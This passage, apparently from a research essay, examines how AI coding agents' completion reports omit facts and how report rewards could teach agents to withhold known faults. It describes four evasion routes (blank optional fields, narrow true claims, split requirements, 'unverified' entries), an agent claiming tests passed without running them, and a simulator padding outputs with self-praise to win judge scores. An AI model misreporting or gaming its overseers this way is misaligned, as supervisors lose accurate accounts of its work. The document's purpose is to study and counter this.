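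### Which omissions matter

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omission more directly, by counting how many logged actions the agent's closing message referred to. They used SWE-chat (5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls), the collection of real coding sessions that Yang and colleagues sampled. Among the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable closing message, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a model reconstructed the mix of actions (reading, writing, running commands and so on) from the message alone, its F1 score against the log was 0.20.

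A model also did about half of the matching between claims and actions. When the researchers checked 99 of its decisions by hand, they found that it had given the agent credit without support in 37 cases and wrongly denied credit in 7. The true share of actions mentioned may therefore be lower than one in eleven.

The low figure is not a fault in itself. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log and would mostly list files that the agent opened and closed again. Rewarding an agent for the share of actions it mentions would therefore teach it to pad its reports. Omission also had little to do with whether the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code. Reports from sessions where that happened left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions.

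An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next, which is harder to measure. Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether the answers to 200 questions would be useful to a supervisor. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, the gap between the reports and the full record was 36.1 points, so the missing facts were not all trivial, although no human has confirmed the models' judgments.

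They also simulated a supervisor with a model that read the reports and wrote the agent's next instructions. Adding one fact missing from the reports changed the instructions 71.8% of the time. But adding a fact already in the reports changed them 52.5% of the time, so adding any text at all accounts for much of the effect. The researchers inspected seven of the new instructions by hand, and only one was explicitly about the added fact.

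An event's importance can also depend on how the run ends. In a session on pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent wanted to compare its fix with the original code. It backed up its changes and put the original files back, but the command crashed before any test ran. The agent then restored its fix from the backup and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports included only the final results, which seems fair because nothing was lost. If the backup had failed, the crash would have been the first thing to report.

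Some important actions are easy to pick out in advance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 actions, 0.3% of the total, that matched patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. The software can list those in every report while adding almost nothing to what the reader has to read.

Reports should also include departures from the plan. In the 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, a log and a report, the further the agent had strayed from its plan, the more the steps in its closing message resembled the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because the reports contain so few claims, and it doesn't show that agents misstated the outcome. But it suggests that an agent's account is least informative about the process when something unexpected has happened. If the agent keeps its plan in a task list, software can mark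 the planned steps that have no matching action.

### Radiologists and their templates

Radiologists have argued for years over whether to use structured or free-text reports, and controlled studies point both ways. Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, randomly assigned 128 participants in an ultrasound course, nearly all of them junior doctors, to write free-text or template reports on prepared cases. The template reports covered 72.4% of the expected items and the free-text ones 20.5%. The study design favored the template, because its users were trained to fill it in and the scoring gave credit for listing normal structures, which a template prompts for and doctors writing freely tend to skip. Biechele, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA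 PET/CT in prostate cancer*, found the reverse in 50 patients. Two specialists judged that relevant information was missing from 54% of the structured reports and 36% of the free-text ones, and that 55% of the structured reports had enough detail to plan surgery, against 83% of the free-text ones. This study's design favored free text. The researchers had rebuilt the structured reports from the free-text ones, which experienced doctors had written and senior colleagues had reviewed, so the template could only lose information. Both formats answered the referring doctor's main question almost every time. A systematic review, *Structured reporting in radiology*, found 63 studies that were too different to combine. On this evidence, a template helps a novice remember what to cover and can get in the way of an expert with a complicated case. Whether an agent is more like the novice or the expert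 probably depends on the task.

A report can miss a finding even when the template has a field for it. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of brain-tumor scans, the template-based reports included many items that free-text reports had left out. But the expert who filled in the template missed a small tumor on the hearing and balance nerve, a bulging artery and a small stroke, although it had fields for tumors, vessels and the type of scan signal that shows a stroke.

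### Remedies and their limits

The simplest addition is a free-text field such as `notes`. Radiologists and referring doctors surveyed in *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine* rated structured reports as more complete but thought that reports would always need some unstructured content. But adding a free-text field does not ensure that the right facts are recorded. The prostate-scan template had free-text fields and its reports still lacked more information, and the free-text summary in CTXGAP raised the overall score by less than one point. The field is worth keeping for facts that fit nowhere else, but it can't be relied on to capture everything the other fields leave out.

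Fields for failed attempts and open risks have better support. In the main CTXGAP sample, the agents could answer questions about failures that readers of their reports almost never could. This gap of 82.3 points was the largest of any category, followed by 64.3 for options the agent had considered and rejected. The gap for risks was only 28.5, perhaps in part because the user asked about risk in every session and never asked what had gone wrong. Adding a free-text summary left the gap for failures almost unchanged, at 81.0.

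Since a bare mention is not enough, each entry should have parts of its own. The pytest failure and the Django risk, which come from different sessions, might look like this:

```json
{
  "failed_attempts": [{
    "tried": "Put the original files back to run the tests on them",
    "result": "The shell stopped before any test ran",
    "then": "Restored the fix from a backup and repeated the comparison"
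  }],
  "open_risks": [{
    "trigger": "Password change, then a request from another device, on a site whose user class lacks the fallback method",
    "effect": "Server error instead of a logout",
    "basis": "Reading the code of get_user()"
  }]
}
```

The `trigger` and `effect` parts require the details that were missing from the Django reports. A program can check part of `failed_attempts`, because the log contains the exit code of every command. It shouldn't require an entry for each failure, because agents mistype commands and a text search that finds nothing also returns an error code. Requiring entries only for failed test commands and for failures while the agent was replacing or deleting files would keep the list short enough to read. Open risks are as hard to check as `doubts`.

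Links from the report into the log could help with facts that the report covers too briefly, which make up more than half of the gap by both annotators' estimates. A claim about an action would link to the tool call. For a claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a link to the action that verified it, and an interface could mark claims without one. A missing link would have exposed the unsupported claim in one session from their sample, where the agent reported that all tests passed but had only searched the test files without running them.

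The links should lead to the full log entry, because the terminal text leaves things out. They also help only if people follow them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface built to help people find an agent's errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy, and interviews in which developers described doing spot checks rather than full reviews. A link has to start from something in the report, so it cannot lead anyone to the 34% to 42% of the gap that the report never mentions. Keeping the agent's session open for questions has the same limit. Agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but a supervisor who doesn't know about a failure has no reason to ask about it.

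## Finding out whether training moves information out of the report

Xu and colleagues found that agents leave facts out of their reports even without being trained to. Training with a report reward could add another kind of omission, in which an agent stops conveying a fact because reports without it score higher. Telling the two apart requires comparing the same agent before and after training. An omission is of the second kind only if the reader learned the fact from the earlier reports but not from the later ones, and the agent still knows it. The agent doesn't have to intend to hide anything, because training makes whatever scored well more common.

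### Four ways out of the fields

Take a variant of the invoice run in which the shop has no refund test. All the shop's tests pass, but the agent then writes a short script that refunds the example order. The script prints 100.00, although the customer paid 90.00, so the agent knows that the shop will lose 10.00 on this refund. Suppose the schema lets the agent choose which checks to list, write its own list of requirements, and leave `doubts` and `notes` empty. The refund problem can then drop out of the report in four ways:

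| Way out | Report before training | Report after training |
|---|---|---|
| An optional field left blank | `doubts`: "Refunds seem to pay back the discount too" | `doubts` is empty |
| A narrow true statement | Lists the invoice tests (passed) and the refund script (wrong amount) | Lists only the invoice tests (passed) |
| A split requirement | "The discount counts once on every order": not met | "The invoice subtracts the discount once": met. "The cart total excludes the discount": met. No entry for refunds |
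| A serious problem in an unscored note | `notes`: "Don't release this yet, because refunds on discounted orders are too high" | `notes`: "Refund code may need a look", or nothing |

Every entry in the last column is true, so the checker has no errors to find there, and it may even score that column higher. Suppose a correct entry earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and one the checker cannot settle earns 0. All the tests pass, so a checker that relies on them marks the candid "not met" as wrong and subtracts 3, while each of the two narrower requirements earns 1. The checker can confirm the invoice tests but may not recognize the agent's own script as a check. If it doesn't, and it averages over the listed checks, the candid list scores 0.5 and the shorter one scores 1.

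Leaving `doubts` blank is also the safest choice, because an entry there can lose points but not earn any. The `notes` field isn't scored, so the reward gives the agent no direct incentive to drop the refund problem from the notes or to keep it there.

Training the report separately from the work does not prevent this, because the training compares several reports on one run and favors the evasive ones. Scoring both versions of the report beforehand, as in the earlier test with three reports on one run, would reveal the problem. Having the software list the checks and supply the requirements removes two of the four ways to evade, but `doubts` and `notes` remain because only the agent can fill them in.

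### What paying for one task does to another

Economists have studied the same problem in performance pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

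In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured results. Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but not of higher-order thinking (task 2), and that teachers would do some of both without extra pay. The best rate for the measured task is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

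Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task's own cost rises. The denominator lowers the rate when the measurement is noisy ($\sigma_1^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$).

The numerator matters more for reports. If both tasks are worth 1 and the measurement is perfect, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other. It falls to 0.5 when they compete ($C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$) and rises to 1.5 when work on one makes the other easier ($C_{12}/C_{22} = -0.5$).

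In an extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus for the thing that can be measured. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner should pay a fixed price if every hour spent on punctuality is an hour not spent on care, and a careless job is worthless.

In a completion report, the scored fields are the measured task and the notes are the unmeasured one. If the report has a length limit, the two compete for space. Work on one may also help with the other, since an agent that has worked out which tests failed can put that in its notes. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a report reward will make agents leave information out of the notes, but it does suggest a weaker reward when the notes contain something essential and space is tight.

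The analogy is weak at explaining why unpaid work still gets done. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point, so they do some of every task even on a fixed wage. A model has only the reporting habits it learned earlier to keep it writing notes. The same parameters produce the fields and the notes, so training on the fields can change those habits even when the notes take no effort to write.

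### When silence gives the seller away

Other research gives a reason for optimism. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller isn't allowed to lie about the number but doesn't have to label the box. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should assume that an unlabeled box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number.

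Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can detect that something is missing. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reports, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase.

The result changes when the buyer can take in only some of the data. Milgrom shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable items, as many as the buyer can absorb. Likewise, an agent that ran ten checks but has room to report only three could list three passes. Even if a skeptical reader assumes that the other seven results were no better than the worst one listed, that one is a pass, so the reader learns nothing about the other seven.

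Withholding information can also work. Managers often hold back information that would move their company's share price, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. The one that applies best to agents is that the reader may not know whether the sender has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that the chain of inferences that would otherwise force disclosure then stops working.

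Suppose an agent knows of a serious problem in 10% of its runs and reports it in half of those. Blank entries come from the other 5% and from the 90% with no known problem, so about one blank in 19 omits a known problem. A reader who investigated every blank would have to check 95 runs out of 100 to find the five with unreported problems.

The two bodies of theory have different consequences for each kind of field:

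| Kind of field | If paid tasks crowd out unpaid ones | If readers treat silence as bad news | If readers can't tell what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, with an exact check | Gets attention, because it pays | A missing entry is an error, so withholding fails | Rarely a problem, because the log has the answer |
| Optional and unscored | Loses attention if it competes with scored fields | Withholding fails only if a blank costs the agent something | Withholding works, because most blanks are innocent |
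| Allows "unverified" | Gets little work if "unverified" pays nearly as well as a definite answer | Withholding fails if the reader assumes the work is broken | Withholding works unless the log shows a check that gave a result |

"Unverified" is the most useful value for an agent withholding a fault it knows about, because it claims that the agent doesn't know. If the agent found the fault by reading the code instead of running a test, the log usually contains nothing to disprove this.

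Unlike the sellers in these economic models, who cannot lie, an agent in training can write something false in any field that no program checks. More importantly, the agent faces a scoring program instead of a buyer, so a reader's skepticism affects what it learns only if the developer builds that skepticism into the reward, for example by scoring a missing entry as a wrong one. The developer can do this for a list of requirements that the software supplies. Doing it for `doubts` would be unfair, because the program does not know whether there was anything to doubt, and the agent would learn to invent doubts.

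### A simulator that learned to praise itself

The closest experimental evidence comes from the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which predicts what an agent would see next, such as a terminal's output after a command or the next screen of a phone app. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the software multiplied the average by five. A program also tested some predictions for correctness and scored them 25 or 0. The team combined the judge's and program's scores at a ratio of nine to one.

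The model raised its scores without becoming more accurate by adding assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The reward probably encouraged both additions. If the ratio applies to each prediction, one extra point from the judge on each of the five scales adds 4.5 to the reward, while the program can add at most 2.5.

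In response, the Qwen Team based part of the reward on the program's verdicts, which the wording could not influence. The team also instructed the judge to separate content with one right answer from open-ended content and to require an exact match for the former, so praise inserted there earned nothing. Finally, the software extracted the prediction and withheld the model's reasoning from the judge.

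Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, an assistant called SALMON that added claims that its answers were helpful or perfect. Its developers introduced a principle against judging its own performance. But Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which judges preferred a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, in less than 1% of comparisons, although specially structured attacks did better.

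In both studies, the models added text that earned higher scores from the judge, but neither system filled in a report about its own work, and neither study tested whether facts disappeared. Added assurances could plausibly displace facts when space is short. None of the training studies discussed so far measured what a reader could learn from an agent's reports before and after it was trained on a report schema, so they leave open whether training moves information out of the report. Agents like those of ANTE write an unscored summary next to scored predictions, so a developer could run a simple first test by comparing the summaries before and after reinforcement learning.

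### An experiment with a planted fact

The proposed experiment below tests whether rewarding an agent for its report makes it stop passing on an important fact that no report field covers. Its expected results are invented for planning.

Suppose the agent has to change how an online shop stores customer addresses. It must run a migration script, a program that reorganizes a database, on a test copy of the database. The researchers add one line to the script's output to indicate that the script deleted the saved addresses of customers with no orders in the past two years. The tests still pass, the changed files are as expected, and the outcome status is correctly "succeeded". Anyone about to release the change would want to know about the deletion, but none of the report's typed fields has a place for it.

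Each of 400 tasks would contain one planted fact of this kind. The starting model would complete every task once, and the software would save the finished runs. The researchers would discard and replace any run in which the planted fact never reached the agent.

They then make copies of the starting model and train them on other tasks, with no planted facts:

| Copy | Form of the report | Reward |
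|---|---|---|
| A | Free text | Task only |
| B | Typed fields | Task only |
| C | Typed fields | Task and report |
| D | Typed fields and notes | Task only |
| E | Typed fields and notes | Task and report |

The notes earn no reward in any copy. All reports have the same length limit, because readers in Xu and colleagues' study learned more from longer reports.

Before training, the starting model writes a report in each of the three forms on each of the 400 saved runs. After training, each copy writes its own form of report on the same runs. The work is identical, so any difference must come from the reporting. A reader model sees only the report and answers one question, such as what will happen to customers' saved addresses if the team releases the change. Another copy of the reader answers from the full log, as in CTXGAP, to confirm that the question is fair. The researchers should also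 ask the reader the question about reports on versions of the tasks without the planted line, to measure how often it guesses.

After filing the report, the agent also has to answer the question directly in a copy of its session. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether an agent that leaves out the deletion knows about it or no longer notices it.

#### Sample size

Readers recovered about half of the facts from ordinary reports in CTXGAP, so 50% is a reasonable starting guess for free text and for notes. Suppose a fall to 40% would be large enough to matter. To detect it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

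$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

reports, which 400 tasks provide. This formula treats the groups as independent. Because every copy reports on the same runs, the real test should be somewhat more sensitive.

The researchers should train each copy three times with different random seeds. That makes 15 training runs and 6,000 reports, plus 1,200 from the starting model. Tasks that share a kind of planted fact will give similar results, so the researchers should resample them as a group, as Xu and colleagues resampled whole software issues.

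Researchers should start with a pilot of about 50 runs. If the untrained agent mentions only 5% of the planted facts in its notes, training has almost nothing to remove, and the researchers need to plant more noticeable facts.

#### What would count for each side

The main comparison is between copies D and E, which differ only in the report reward. The table gives four possible outcomes, with the share of planted facts that the reader learns from reports with notes:

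| Before training | D: task reward only | E: task and report reward | E's agent, asked directly | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 90% | The report reward moved the fact out of the report |
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 90% | No sign of displacement |
| 50% | 37% | 36% | 90% | Training on tasks made reports poorer, whatever the report reward |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 60% | The agent stopped noticing or retaining the fact |

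Displacement should count as established only if E is at least 10 points below D in all three repetitions and the answers to direct questions show no comparable fall. The result should count against displacement only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes a fall of 10 points. With 400 reports per group, that interval extends about 7 points either side of the measured difference, so a difference near zero would be convincing evidence against displacement, but a fall of 5 points would be inconclusive.

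A finding of no displacement means little if the training had no effect. The researchers should therefore include some tasks whose fault belongs in a typed field, such as a failed test. Copy E should report those faults more accurately than copy D. If it doesn't, the reward was too weak for the experiment to show whether training displaces information.

If readers learn the planted fact from half of the free-text reports but almost none of the reports with typed fields, even before training, the loss comes from the schema rather than the reward. If copy C also reports faults more accurately than copy B, the developer can decide whether that accuracy is worth the missing facts.

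The grading needs care because each report is graded on one question. When Xu and colleagues reworded the reference answers for 300 questions, the grades changed for 18.3% of the answers based on reports, although the average gap moved by only one point. Questions with short factual answers should reduce this noise. Researchers should also finalize the questions and grading rules before they see any trained agent's report.

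The researchers can't tell from saved runs whether a trained agent would also work differently, for example by running only easy tests. To find out, they would have to repeat the comparison on runs that the trained copies carry out themselves. In those runs, an agent that takes a shortcut may never see the planted fact, and the researchers can use the log to count how often that happens.

### Keeping information in

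If the experiment finds displacement, or if a developer lacks the resources to run it, several counter-measures are available. The sources here do not test them as remedies for displacement, so the case for each rests on argument.

**Fields that vary between tasks.** The software could draw four fields at random from a pool of forty once the agent has stopped working. Each field would appear in 10% of the reports, so the agent couldn't safely ignore any of them. This also teaches the agent to answer whatever the schema requires, rather than to volunteer information. In a stricter version, the agent writes its notes before it sees the four fields. A reader model then tries to fill in the fields from the notes alone, and the checker compares its entries with the log. The notes earn credit for facts that a program can verify. But the pool contains only topics that somebody thought of, so the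 deleted addresses would still be missing unless one of the forty fields covered lost data.

**Unannounced audits of the notes.** A person, or a slow and careful automatic process, could read the full log for a random sample of runs and penalize notes that omit something serious. If leaving out a fact gains the agent $g$, auditors read a share $f$ of the runs and notice an omission with probability $d$, the penalty has to exceed

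$$\frac{g}{f\,d}.$$

If the gain is 0.1, 5% of runs are audited and each audit has a one-in-two chance of noticing, the penalty must be above 4. That is far more than the report rewards that are safe next to a task reward of 1, and such a rare, large penalty would make training erratic. It is easier to reduce the gain, for example by supplying the list of requirements. When several reports on the same run compete, the auditor should grade all of them, because it only has to read the log once and grading only some would let chance decide which report wins.

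Audits are probably more valuable as a measurement than as a source of reward. If their results never affect the reward, training cannot teach the agent to satisfy the auditor, and the measured share of serious omissions stays reliable. A developer who wants to use audits for both purposes should keep two separate sets. For either set, the agent's instructions should not reveal that an audit is coming, or the agent may learn to write fuller notes only when told to expect one.

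Agents can usually answer direct questions about their runs, so after the report is filed, the software can ask a copy of each session the same few questions, such as what failed along the way and what could go wrong after release. A fact that appears in the answers but not in the report is a likely omission, and a reader can see it without having known to ask. This works only while the answers earn no reward. If they are rewarded, the agent has the same incentive to answer narrowly as it does when filling in the report's fields. Even without a reward, training on the report may affect how the agent answers, so a developer should compare a sample of the answers with the log.

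Using a model to judge the notes gives them a score, but it brings back the dependence on a model's opinion that the schema was meant to remove. Newer detectors are better than the judges in earlier studies. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. On 419 real reports it reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93.06%, about 13 points above the same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. But the detector only checks the claims a report makes, so an empty note would pass, and adding a risky but important guess to a note with three safe statements would make it do worse.

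A judge can check for omissions if it knows what the notes should contain. The developer could plant facts in some training tasks, separate from those in the test, and have the judge decide only whether the notes convey each one. Because the judge isn't rating quality, there is less room for flattery. The Qwen Team's experience supports asking such narrow questions. When it asked a judge which of two predictions was closer to the truth, training converged slowly because the judge's preference was unstable when both were plausible. Agents may still learn to copy every warning into their notes, so the reward also needs a length limit or a penalty for trivial entries.

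A developer could have the trained agent fill in the typed fields while a copy saved before the report training writes the notes from the same session. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to employers to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives for one don't draw effort away from the other. The copy isn't trained on the report reward, so that reward cannot push facts out of its notes. However, the copy would still leave out as much as it always did, and writing the notes would require another pass over the whole session. It also couldn't explain choices whose reasons aren't in the session.
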